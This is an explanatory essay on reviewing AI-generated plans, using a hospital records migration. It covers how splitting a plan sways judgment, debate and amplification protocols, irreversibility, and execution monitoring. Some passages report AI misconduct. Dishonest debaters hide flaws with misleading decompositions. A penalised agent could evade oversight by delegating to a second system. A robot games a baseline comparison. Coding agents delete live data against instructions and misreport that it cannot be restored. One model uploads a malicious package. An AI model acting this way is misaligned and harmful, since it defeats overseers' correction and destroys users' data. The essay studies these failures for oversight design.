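The best-known experiment on how splitting a problem affects judgment used a fault tree for a car that won't start. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to estimate what share of failures belonged to each branch of the diagram. One group saw six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. Another group saw the diagram with three of the named branches removed, and should have assigned those failures to "all other problems".

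Students moved few of the failures from the missing branches into the last category. With the full tree, they put 7.8% of failures there. Without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, that figure should have risen to 46.8%, but it reached only 14%. When the researchers removed the battery, fuel and engine branches instead, it should have risen to 61.1% but reached only 22.7%. Experienced mechanics did better, but they still increased the last category by only about half as much as they should have. A branch also seemed more important to participants when the diagram split it in two.

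Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People might not think of causes they can't see, they might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they might trust the diagram to be complete. The experiment suggested that failing to think of unseen causes is a broad problem, and that uncertainty about branches sometimes adds to it. If so, warning reviewers that a list may be incomplete will help only a little, because they still have to think of what is missing.

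Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, gave a more general account. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H over an alternative A is

*P*(H, A) = *s*(H) / (*s*(H) + *s*(A))

where *s* is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. Listing the parts of H usually brings more evidence to mind. Suppose "the migration fails" has a support of 1 against 4 for success, which gives 20%. If "the network, the old server or something else fails" raises the support to 2, the judged chance of failure becomes 33%, although nothing about the migration has changed. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average, while the estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural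 causes added up to 73%.

Tversky and Koehler tested whether estimates rise only because people take the mention of a cause as a hint that it is common. They asked students to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the student's own phone number. The digit gave no hint about how common that number was, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

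The effect doesn't always appear. Support theory implies that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports some pairs that added up to more and others that added up to less. In 2004, the psychologist Steven Sloman and colleagues found that listing unusual examples of an event could lower its judged probability. So a planner who wants failure to look unlikely could leave it as one vague item or illustrate it with unusual examples, such as a meteor strike.

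### Splitting the plan or splitting the requirements

The choice of pieces also affects AI judges. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested AI models on deciding whether a reference text fully or only partly supported an answer. An answer that left something out counted as partly supported. In one design, the model split the answer into claims and looked for each in the reference. In another, it split the reference and looked for each part in the answer. In a third, it used a rubric to judge the answer as a whole. The table shows how often each judge recognised that an answer was incomplete.

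| Judge | Split the answer | No split | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 46.5% | 87% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% |

The claims in an incomplete answer can all be true, so a judge who checks them one by one finds nothing wrong. When the bad answers contained common misconceptions instead of gaps, splitting the answer worked about as well as using the rubric, or better.

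The table probably overstates the difference. Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping only the first half of a list, and splitting the reference is almost exactly the right test for that kind of omission. The rubric also mentioned completeness, while the instructions for splitting the answer didn't. Still, the steps of a plan resemble the claims in an answer. Checking them can reveal a bad step, but to find a missing one the reviewer has to split something else, such as the list of everything that writes to the old system. The hospital would have to compile that reference itself, whereas Zhang gave the judges one.

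No single way of splitting works best in every case. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which how the text was split affected fact-checking results but didn't reliably improve them across texts of different lengths and checkers of different strengths.

### When the planner chooses

A reviewer can arguably learn the most from an honest planner's own split, because the planner knows why each step is there and which steps depend on it. If the planner writes "close the old system, so that nothing can write to it during or after the transfer", the reviewer can ask whether locking the staff accounts achieves that. An outsider splitting the plan sees only "close the old system". The planner can also say which steps it was least sure about. Barnes and Christiano want something similar from debate in general, where a model that recommends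 a plan because it expects certain consequences should say what they are.

Using the planner's own steps also takes little extra work, because a planner that works in stages has already split the plan. But an AI system may not show its stages unless someone asks. *OrchestraBench* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 small three-step arithmetic tasks. When told to solve a task in one go, the model got every answer right but reported only 37% of the intermediate results. When told to plan first, it reported all of them. The tasks were very easy, so this shows only that a correct answer can come without any intermediate results to check.

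However, an honest planner may not have a split to share. Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest debater sometimes has to present an argument that differs from the reasoning behind its answer, because that reasoning relied on intuitions or shortcuts. A planner may likewise have put together its list of steps afterwards for the reviewer. An honest planner's split also leaves out whatever the planner overlooked. The people who wrote the hospital's plan hadn't thought of the laboratory machine, so none of their steps covered it.

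A dishonest planner can choose a split that hides the plan's flaw. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debate experiments run at OpenAI in 2019. Dishonest debaters often broke physics problems down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the other side's framework than when they built their own argument.

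A split can also fail to preserve the original question, even when nobody means to mislead. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini split questions into an average of about nine subtasks each, answered the ones it was confident about, and sent the rest, about a fifth, to people. On the questions the model had found hardest, this raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 10 points for fact-finding. Accuracy fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions and didn't change on three tests of spotting deception.

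In the deception tests, the model had divided up the subject matter of the conversations. It produced subtasks about gardening advice, for example, but none about whether the AI system giving the advice was behaving suspiciously. The final test set had only 122 questions across eight sources, so the individual figures are rough, and the people were not experts. But the explanation doesn't depend on the exact figures, since nobody can answer a question that isn't included in the subtasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still treats as open which tasks can be split usefully and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when they are split.

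### When the supervisor chooses

In amplification, a person chooses the subquestions. The person knows what matters (in the hospital's case, perhaps allergy notes first and staff overtime much later) and has no reason to hide a flaw, but choosing subquestions takes a person's time. Irving and colleagues describe training a separate part of the system, the questioner, to imitate the subquestions people write, but it also learns people's habits, including what they forget to ask.

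Irving and colleagues warn that people may be unable to find subquestions strong enough to expose an inconsistency, especially when very many could be relevant. They think debate has an advantage here. Amplification needs a tree ten levels deep to choose the best of 1,024 vacation destinations by comparing pairs, whereas the vacation debate can end after Bob's first reply.

Some good subquestions are hard to think of but easy to answer, such as what else writes to the old system, which any database administrator could say. Even when subquestions are easy to think of, they can be hard to answer. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), some pieces of a difficult research task will still be matters of judgment on which experts disagree, such as how much weight an experiment deserves. In such cases, splitting helps only if people judge each piece more reliably than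 they would judge the whole. That seems likely for the path of a blood result, but less likely for whether the ward is ready.

The supervisor may also ask questions that the AI system can't answer. In a reply to a reader, Barnes said that a tree that contains such questions and reaches a wrong answer can look the same as a good tree with the right answer, unless somebody unpacks the whole tree.

### When an opponent chooses

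An opponent sees the finished plan and is rewarded for dividing it in a way that exposes its weakness. Bob, for example, could ignore the departments and follow the blood result. Irving and colleagues note that amplification can gain this advantage too, by training the questioner to expose flaws in the answers.

This requires a second system about as capable as the planner, and a sound plan's author must spend time answering objections. A dishonest Bob can also exploit the split. If he lists thirty ways a sound migration could fail, support theory suggests that many judges will overestimate the total risk. The judge must also be able to use what Bob finds, and Elasky and colleagues found that some AI judges are too weak to do so.

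In many debate protocols, Alice divides the plan and Bob only picks one of her pieces. Li and colleagues proved that if her conclusion is false, he still has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false piece at each level, whatever pieces she chooses.

But the theorem assumes that all parties agree on the combination rule before the debate, and that a person can easily verify it. Whenever the rule accepts a split, correct verdicts on the pieces must produce the correct verdict on the whole. The rule may reject splits that are hard to verify, and a debater who proposes a rejected split loses immediately.

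The proof relies on this condition, under which the rule never turns correct verdicts into a false conclusion. So if Alice's conclusion is false, at least one of her verdicts on the pieces must be wrong, and there is an error for Bob to find.

The rule "if every step is acceptable, the plan is acceptable" fails for the hospital's swapped plan, which loses 60 entries although each of its five steps is acceptable on its own. If the rule met the condition, Bob would have at least a one-in-five chance of picking a false piece. No piece is false, so his chance is zero, and more debates won't improve it. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) describes the same failure in fact-checking, where a bad split can lead to a wrong verdict on a claim even if every verdict on its parts is right.

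The theorem still holds, but this rule doesn't meet its condition. To see that, the parties have to know how the steps affect each other, and they often disagree about exactly that. Alice could repair the rule by adding a sixth piece: "nothing between or outside these steps puts an entry at risk". The rule would then be sound, but nearly all of the difficulty would be in checking the sixth piece.

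### Challenging the split itself

Two devices from the human debate experiments let Bob attack more than the individual pieces. For one of them, Barnes and Christiano added a "meta-debate" question to each round about which side's answer is better, given all the claims made in that round. If Alice's claims are true but together give a false impression, Bob can choose to continue the debate on that question.

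For the hospital, the question would be "If staff carry out these five steps as written, will every entry reach the new system?" Bob says no, and the debate turns to the hour between the transfer and the closing of the old system. The disputed rule is now a piece that the judge can rule on, though it may be a large one. In a plan with fifty steps, it covers 1,225 pairs of steps as well as everything outside the plan, and Bob still has to know where the problem is.

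The second device, cross-examination, is meant to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguity. Bob can question a copy of Alice saved at the moment she made a statement, so the copy doesn't know which part of her argument he later attacked. In one of the physics debates, the dishonest debater argued that when air escaped from a bubble inside an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increased and water spilled over. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when the opponent disputed the displacement, and the ice plus the air when the opponent disputed the spill. A saved copy would have to choose one meaning without knowing which one would help the argument later.

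The word "closed" in the hospital's plan allows the same trick. Bob asks the copy whether "closed" means that staff can't log in or that nothing can write to the database.

- If it means that staff can't log in, he disputes the claim that no entries arrive after the transfer.
- If it means that nothing can write to the database, he disputes the claim that locking the staff accounts achieves this.
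- If the copies give different answers, he shows the judge both.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it uses little of the judge's time. Barnes and colleagues could only approximate it with people, for example by going back to an earlier round when an answer was surprising. With an AI planner, developers could save a copy of it after each statement. Neither method helps much if Alice and Bob have both overlooked the laboratory machine, though asking what "closed" means might lead someone to check.

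### Several splits at once

The hospital could ask several people to divide up the plan independently. This takes more work, but the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how much they have all missed. Suppose one reviewer lists ten ways to lose an entry and another lists eight, with four on both lists. The first reviewer found half of the second's items. If she also found half of all the ways to lose an entry, there are about 20. The two reviewers together found 14, so they missed about six. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

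The estimate will be too low if some dangers are obvious to everybody and others to nobody. Two copies of one AI model might produce nearly identical lists and miss the same dangers, which would wrongly suggest that the lists were almost complete.

Giving the different splits to separate reviewers may also matter. In a fourth design, Zhang had a single judge split both the answer and the reference in one pass. GPT-4.1 then recognised 61% of the incomplete answers, compared with 87% when it split only the reference.

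Reviewers who divide a plan differently judge different pieces of it, so the hospital needs a way to combine their verdicts. Four departments approve the migration, but one reviewer who followed a blood result through it objects. A majority vote would let the plan go ahead, but her objection should be enough to stop it if nobody can fault her account of where the result goes.

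## What changes when a mistaken step cannot be undone?

OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised the error had spread and expected people to find more.

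Withdrawal works well in mathematics because papers state which earlier results they use. Anyone who finds a false lemma can look up what depends on it, recheck those results and leave the rest alone. The hospital can do something similar for only part of the night. Staff who notice at two in the morning that the laboratory machine is still writing to the old system can disconnect it and copy the results across, but by five past six the disks are blank and there is nothing left to copy.

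This contrast has exceptions. Withdrawing a theorem does not help people who have already acted on it. If a company chose its encryption because of a false proof, for example, someone might read its messages before the correction came out. Most actions can also be undone. Staff can reopen the old system, repeat a transfer or move a ward back.

### What counts as undoing an action

*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), a paper on automated planning, calls an action uniformly reversible over a set of states if the same sequence of further actions restores the original state, whichever state in the set the action was taken in. Turning a lamp on is uniformly reversible over the states in which the lamp is off, because turning it off again restores them. If the set also includes states in which the lamp is already on, no single sequence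 restores the original state in every case.

Erasing a disk has the same problem on a larger scale. A disk that held 45 blood results and a disk that held nothing both end up blank, so no fixed procedure that starts from a blank disk can restore both. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses a general version of this as a quick test of whether an action can be undone. If an action changes something whose earlier value its preconditions don't fix, it has no undo guaranteed to work from every state.

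A backup avoids this problem by narrowing the set of states. Erasing the old disks is reversible from any state in which the new system holds every entry, since staff could write the entries back. Step 5 appeared reversible in this sense in the hospital's first plan, before anyone had thought of the laboratory machine, but it isn't in the swapped plan, which loses 60 entries. Step 5 is worded the same way in both plans, so a reviewer can't tell whether it is reversible without knowing what the earlier steps did.

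It is harder to define whether a step can be undone when actions have costs and uncertain outcomes. Canonaco and colleagues describe a shopping agent for which every action has a cost of 1, except returning an item, which has a cost of 10. The agent can undo adding an item to the cart by taking it out, at a cost of 1. To undo an order that hasn't shipped, it cancels the order, searches again and puts the item back in the cart, at a cost of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent has to return the item instead of cancelling, and the cost is at least 12. The item may also become unavailable while the agent is adding it, and the agent then has to search again. Because this can happen repeatedly, the cost has no upper limit, even if the agent is certain to succeed eventually.

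They looked for undo procedures for 1,871 actions from standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and changing tyres.

| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Undo guaranteed within a fixed cost | 383 |
| Undo guaranteed eventually, with no limit on cost | 506 |
| Undo possible, but no guarantee found | 11 |
| No undo exists | 158 |
| Tests could not decide | 813 |

Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could act alone when an action is guaranteed to be easy to undo, and otherwise ask a person. On this list, it would have to ask about four actions in five. Better tests would lower that figure, because many of the 813 undecided actions may turn out to be easy to undo.

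Compensating for a change is also different from restoring the earlier state. If the hospital loses the result of a blood sample taken at three in the morning, it can take another at nine. The second sample may be good enough, but it measures the patient's blood at nine, so it may miss a dangerous rise in potassium that lasted an hour during the night. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental decisions, makes a similar point about a forest cleared for farming. A new forest can grow there and look much like the old one but have different ecological features.

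A plan reviewer can reasonably call a step irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state, or if restoring it would take more resources than the step was worth.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why an irreversible choice under uncertainty needs a stricter test than comparing average benefits. Suppose a hospital is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 100 or −80, while doing nothing is worth 0. The hospital could act now, act now with a way to undo the action that limits the loss to 20, or give up 5 to wait until it knows which outcome it would get.

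| Choice | Good case | Bad case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, no undo | 100 | −80 | 10 |
| Act now, with the undo | 100 | −20 | 40 |
| Wait, then decide | 95 | −5 | 45 |

A reviewer who only checks whether the action has a positive expected value will approve it, because that value is 10. But acting now gives up the chance to wait, which is worth 35 more. The ability to undo the action is worth 30, so if the hospital can't wait, it should be willing to pay up to that much for that ability.

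Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Someone who waits to learn which case is true can make the best choice in each, for an average payoff of (100 + 0)/2 = 50 here. Someone who has to decide in advance can only pick the choice with the highest average payoff, which is 10 here. The difference of 40 is the option value, before subtracting anything lost by waiting. This difference can never be negative, because someone who waits can always ignore what they learned and do what they would have done anyway.

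As Fisher points out, the option to postpone is valuable only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime. The hospital gains nothing by waiting a week if it will know no more about the transfer next Saturday than it does tonight. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone went ahead. Some facts about a new records system emerge only once people use it, and in that case a small trial is better than a delay.

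The result is also simplest for all-or-nothing choices. If the hospital can choose how many disks to erase, the chance of learning more later doesn't always favour erasing fewer now. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that the exceptions are rarer than earlier economists had thought.

Option value may also matter less than getting the ordinary estimates right. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries. Few studies have measured option value, so it's hard to know how typical this result is.

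### Where to spend the review

A reviewer with limited time should generally check most carefully the steps that can't be undone. Suppose step 1, the first copy, has a 10% chance of failing, and repeating it takes two hours of staff time. Step 5 has a 1% chance of destroying entries that the hospital values at 3,000 hours. The expected loss is 0.2 hours for step 1 and 30 hours for step 5, so step 5 deserves far more attention even though it is one-tenth as likely to go wrong.

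Most of that attention should go to other parts of the plan. The instruction to erase the disks is clear, but following it is dangerous if anything has left an entry on them and nowhere else. The reviewer can start from the irreversible step and work backwards, checking whether anything might have done so.

The planner can help by putting irreversible steps late. If the hospital keeps the disks in a locked room for a month, the wards will have used the new system for thousands of patients before anyone decides whether to erase the disks. A doctor looking for a missing potassium result would probably have found the problem on the first morning. But patient data could leak from the room until the disks are erased, so the hospital has to weigh that risk against the extra evidence.

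A step may also be reversible only for a limited time. The shopping agent can easily cancel an order only until the item ships. The hospital can easily return to the old system on the first morning, but after a week it would also have to move a week of new entries back. A reviewer therefore needs to know how long each step stays reversible and whether anyone would notice a mistake in that time.

### Penalising side effects

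From about 2018, researchers tried to train AI systems to be cautious about irreversible effects. They wanted a general penalty for such effects, so that nobody would have to list every object, such as a vase, that a robot must not break.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability. In its simplest form, it is the share of possible states that the system could have reached if it had done nothing, but can't reach now. If a robot could have put a room into any of ten arrangements, and breaking a vase leaves only five, the penalty is 5/10. Moving the vase adds no penalty because the robot can move it back.

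The difficulty was choosing what to compare with. Comparing with the starting state gives the robot a reason to prevent other people's irreversible actions too. In one test case, a robot beside a conveyor belt stops a customer from eating the sushi. Comparing with what would have happened had the robot never acted causes a different problem. A robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls, then puts it back and lets it smash, because that is what would have happened without the robot.

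Krakovna's team fixed this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But under this comparison, a robot that opens a door is penalized immediately for the vase that the wind will blow over, and then has no reason to shut the door again.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced in 2019, compares goals instead of states. It penalizes an action according to how much the action raises or lowers the system's ability to achieve a list of other goals. Breaking things usually lowers that ability, and seizing resources raises it. In small grid worlds the method avoided side effects even when the goals on the list were random, and a 2020 study extended it to a larger game. Stuart Armstrong then pointed out that the system could avoid the penalty by building a second system to act for it while keeping its own abilities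 unchanged.

Both methods assume that doing nothing is a safe alternative, which isn't true for a surgeon halfway through an operation. They would also discourage the hospital's step 5, whose purpose is to permanently destroy the old data. They were designed for systems trained from scratch in small simulated worlds, whereas today's agents are mostly language models that issue commands on real computers. For these agents, developers rely more on permissions, backups and human approval. Canonaco and colleagues keep part of the older idea in their recovery budgets, but use it to decide when to ask a person.

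### Low stakes and high stakes

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) divides the problem of making AI systems do what people want into a low-stakes part and handling catastrophes. Decisions are low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of them and care instead about average performance over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. In this setting, if the system behaves badly, retraining corrects it before anything irreversibly bad happens.

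He also gives a formula for the aim, which is to lose no more than about *D* × *k* × √*T* compared with a system that always does what people want. Here *D* is the most that any one decision can matter, *k* is the number of decisions made before the system can learn from one, and *T* is the total number of decisions. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system makes a million choices, each worth at most one hour of staff time, and learns from each after 100 more. The limit is then about 1 × 100 × 1,000, or 100,000 hours, which is a tenth of an hour per choice. After 100 million choices, it falls to a hundredth of an hour per choice.

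If one choice could destroy records worth 10,000 hours, the same formula would allow a loss of a billion hours, which is too high a limit to be useful. For modern AI systems, the formula is a target that has not been proved. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simpler learning problems, and Christiano argues informally that neural networks should behave similarly.

When the stakes are low, reviewers can check a random sample of decisions afterwards and use their verdicts for retraining. When the stakes are high, they need to judge the decision before it is carried out. Making a high-stakes decision reversible can lower the stakes enough for it to be reviewed afterwards, as when a hospital keeps its disks for a month.

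Low stakes don't guarantee safety, however. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of tiny steps. Things could still go badly wrong if people couldn't understand the steps. One reader of his post later argued that current methods have mostly solved the low-stakes problem, but that seems too optimistic, because retraining helps only if people can recognise a bad decision after seeing its results.

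### Agents that destroyed data

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried a rollback anyway and it worked. The agent had been wrong both about what it was allowed to do and about whether the deletion could be undone, so a reviewer shouldn't rely on an agent's judgment of either. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was automatically separating live databases from development ones and working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

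Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. A backup restores the data as it was when the backup was made, so anything newer is lost unless there is another copy.

An agent can cause irreversible loss while doing a task that sounds harmless. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that a law professor asked Claude to renumber pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season. Nobody reviewing the request to renumber pages would have marked it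 as irreversible, because the danger lay in the commands the agent could run.

These agents also work too fast for anyone to step in. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding tool Cursor deleted the database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* gives an alleged rate of about 466 files a second. At that rate, a person watching the screen would have lost thousands of files before reaching the keyboard. The check has to come before the command runs, or the computer has to keep deleted files for a while.

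Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The count also doesn't show how often agents fail, since nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. But the cases show that some users have given agents the power to destroy things the users hadn't backed up.

Publishing, like deletion, can be impossible to undo. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, fifteen real systems installed it. Taking the package down would prevent further installations but wouldn't undo those fifteen.

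### Waiting can be irreversible too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that, taken literally, every loss is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. His example is an oil project delayed for five years, which means the oil is never available during those years. Waiting therefore also causes irreversible losses, so "avoid irreversible steps" can't simply mean "wait".

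Climate change is the standard example. A government that builds expensive equipment to cut emissions can't get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. If it waits for better evidence, some of the gases emitted in the meantime will stay in the atmosphere for centuries. The OECD chapter treats both the spending and the emissions as irreversible and includes them in the calculation. Sunstein thinks early precautions may be the better way to keep options open.

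In the earlier example, waiting was worth 45, a gain of 50 minus a loss of 5 from the delay. Suppose waiting also carries a 10% chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 400 and ends the opportunity. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 400 − 5 = 0, and acting at once is better even if it cannot be undone.

Sunstein also describes a second sense of irreversibility, in which nothing that might replace the lost thing is of the same kind, as with an extinct species. He thinks this calls for a certain way of thinking about the loss, but doesn't by itself determine how much to spend on preventing it. A patient's death is also irreversible in this sense, and it could result from moving the records too soon or from keeping them on a failing server. A reviewer who asks for another week should have to explain what could go wrong during that week and whether anyone could fix it, just as the planner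 does for erasing the disks.

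## What can carrying out a plan reveal that argument cannot?

Two debaters could keep arguing about whether anything will write to the hospital's old system after it closes, because each answer brings in new claims to dispute. The hospital can settle the question for one ward by moving that ward and seeing what happens. Execution feedback is information gained by carrying out part of a plan and observing the result.

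### Moving one ward first

Suppose the hospital moves ward 6 to the new system on a Saturday night, leaves the other nineteen on the old system and erases nothing. Ward 6 has about 10,000 of the hospital's 200,000 entries.

| Forecast on Saturday | What staff know on Sunday |
|---|---|
| Copying should finish before the morning shift | Ward 6's entries took 12 minutes |
| Allergy notes should arrive intact | Two long notes lost their last lines |
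| The ward can probably manage on paper | It ran out of forms at two o'clock |
| Nothing should write to the old system for this ward | A blood result did, at ten past three |

The doctor who ordered the blood test looked for the result at eight and couldn't find it. Staff traced it to the old database. Nobody had to think of the laboratory machine beforehand to find the problem, because a doctor who needs a result will notice that it is missing without knowing why.

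Sunday's results from ward 6 are only evidence about the other wards. At ward 6's speed, copying all twenty would take four hours, but intensive care may store a kind of record that ward 6 never uses. The trial is best at finding faults that the wards share. If the transfer program cuts off long notes everywhere, copying one ward is enough to reveal it. If each ward has an independent 5% chance of a problem, the trial will probably find nothing, and there is still a 62% chance that at least one of the other nineteen has a problem.

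Carrying out a step also produces a record, and the halving method works on records even though it fails on forecasts. Suppose staff save the state of the new system after each of 1,024 operations, and an allergy note present at the start is missing at the end. If a lost note stays lost, they can find the operation that removed it by checking ten of the saved states.

The drawback of moving wards one at a time is that, until the last ward moves, a patient who goes from ward 6 to ward 9 has records in two systems.

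### Checking the rest of the plan before each step

In the early 1970s, the Stanford Research Institute had a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. A program called STRIPS made its plans, and a second program, PLANEX, supervised their execution (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972). *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* gives the general reason for such a supervisor: a robot needs to monitor its own success if its software can't fully model its surroundings.

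PLANEX is an early example of execution monitoring, which tests during a run whether the rest of the plan can still work. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, shows how to derive the tests by working backwards. The condition after the last step is whatever proves that the robot has reached its goal. The condition before each step is what that step needs, plus everything the later steps need that the step doesn't bring about.

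Before each move, PLANEX checks these conditions from last to first and carries out the latest step whose condition holds. It therefore skips steps that have become unnecessary and repeats steps that failed. If no condition holds, it calls STRIPS to find a new plan that makes any one of them true, so a few extra steps can be enough to return to the original plan.

Fikes works through a task in which the robot has to bring three boxes together. Its model of the rooms has three mistakes: it puts box 1 in the wrong place, leaves out box 5 and shows a closed door as open. The robot sets off for box 1, bumps into box 5, photographs it and adds it to the model. It tries again and finds that box 1 isn't where it expected but is already next to box 2, so PLANEX skips pushing them together. The robot then reaches the closed door, and STRIPS plans a route through two other doors to fetch box 3.

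Before the hospital erases the disks, the new system must hold every entry. Staff who ran the comparison after the transfer, at half past midnight, would find nothing wrong. PLANEX would test this condition again at six, just before the erasure, and find 45 results missing.

The monitor would then work backwards to the condition for the transfer, which is that the old system is closed and the new one holds the first copy. If its model still listed the old system as closed, it would repeat the transfer, pick up the 45 results and erase the disks. The machine produces a result about every seven minutes, and the next one would have nowhere to be stored. The monitor would have repaired the damage but not its cause, because it tests conditions against its model and nobody had corrected that part of the model, which is also why the robot headed for a closed door.

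Somebody also has to turn what happens into a form the monitor can use. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes a later planner that avoids this difficulty by assuming that new information arrives as logical statements. In a hospital, a person may have to work out that "the doctor can't find a potassium result" means "the new system lacks an entry".

### Committing to the next few steps

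Controllers in oil refineries and chemical plants replan even when nothing has gone wrong. A controller calculates the best settings for a fixed period ahead, applies only the first, measures the plant and then recalculates. Engineers call this receding-horizon control because the end of the planning period keeps moving forward.

A hospital could likewise plan the move of all twenty wards but approve only ward 6's move, then revise the plan and approve the next two. The reviewer considers the whole plan each time, which avoids the problem with debating each action in isolation. A wrong forecast also does much less harm, because the hospital approves only a few moves at a time.

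Repairing faults as a plan is carried out can make it much more likely to succeed. If ten steps each have an independent 5% chance of a fault, the plan succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If staff catch and repair four faults in five, each step has a 1% chance of an unrepaired fault, and the plan succeeds about 90% of the time. If they repair half the faults, it succeeds about 78% of the time. To reach 90% by reading alone, a reviewer would have to remove four-fifths of the faults before anyone started. The calculation assumes that staff can still repair a fault when they find it, so it doesn't apply to steps like erasing the disks.

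### Experiments with AI agents

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) calls an agent open-loop if it plans from the first observation and carries out that plan whatever it observes later, and closed-loop if it adjusts to what it observes. Several recent experiments compare the two.

*AEROS* (2026) gave a robot a task in which one alignment failed 30% of the time. One version planned once, and the other replanned after every step. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 165 tasks on websites, with one model writing the plan and another, the executor, carrying it out. *WebDART* (2025) tested a GPT-4o agent that could revise its plan when it found something useful, such as a filter on a shopping site.

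| Experiment | Fixed plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| *AEROS*, 100 trials | 70% | 100% |
| Erdogan and colleagues, trained executor | 43.63% | 53.94% |
| Erdogan and colleagues, untrained executor | 29.63% | 44.24% |
| *WebDART*, shopping tasks | 18.8% | 26.5% |

The robot result follows almost directly from the design. A fixed plan fails whenever the alignment fails, while the version that replanned could try again, taking 0.7 extra steps on average. The web results are more informative. One task was to follow the top contributor to a software project. The first plan couldn't include that person's name, but the planner could add it once the executor had opened the list of contributors. Some of the improvement may instead come from the extra training examples that Erdogan and colleagues gave the planner that revised its plans. In *WebDART*, revising also cut the average shopping task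 from 32.9 steps to 18.2, though one of the four kinds of website was an exception to the general improvement.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that agents completed significantly more of their subgoals after they had explored a website and replanned once. But for plans in ordinary language, the share of steps that perfectly matched a human-written plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. A reviewer who judged the plans by how closely they resembled a person's would have preferred the original plans, which worked less well.

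Replanning too often can make a model perform worse. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on two tasks, searching a network and playing a survival game, 100 times each. The model did best when it planned at intermediate intervals, rather than at every step or never. When it planned at every step, it also turned back most often in the network, which suggests that it kept abandoning routes it had started.

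*PilotRL* (2025) found the opposite for a smaller Llama model in a different simulated world. Updating the plan only every five steps gave a success rate 14.96% lower than updating it at every step. But the model had been trained with updates at every step, so the test favoured that schedule. The two results are compatible if frequent replanning helps agents that are good at it and disrupts those that aren't. Paglieri and colleagues also trained a small model to decide when to plan. It scored slightly higher than the untrained 70-billion-parameter model while writing 85% less text.

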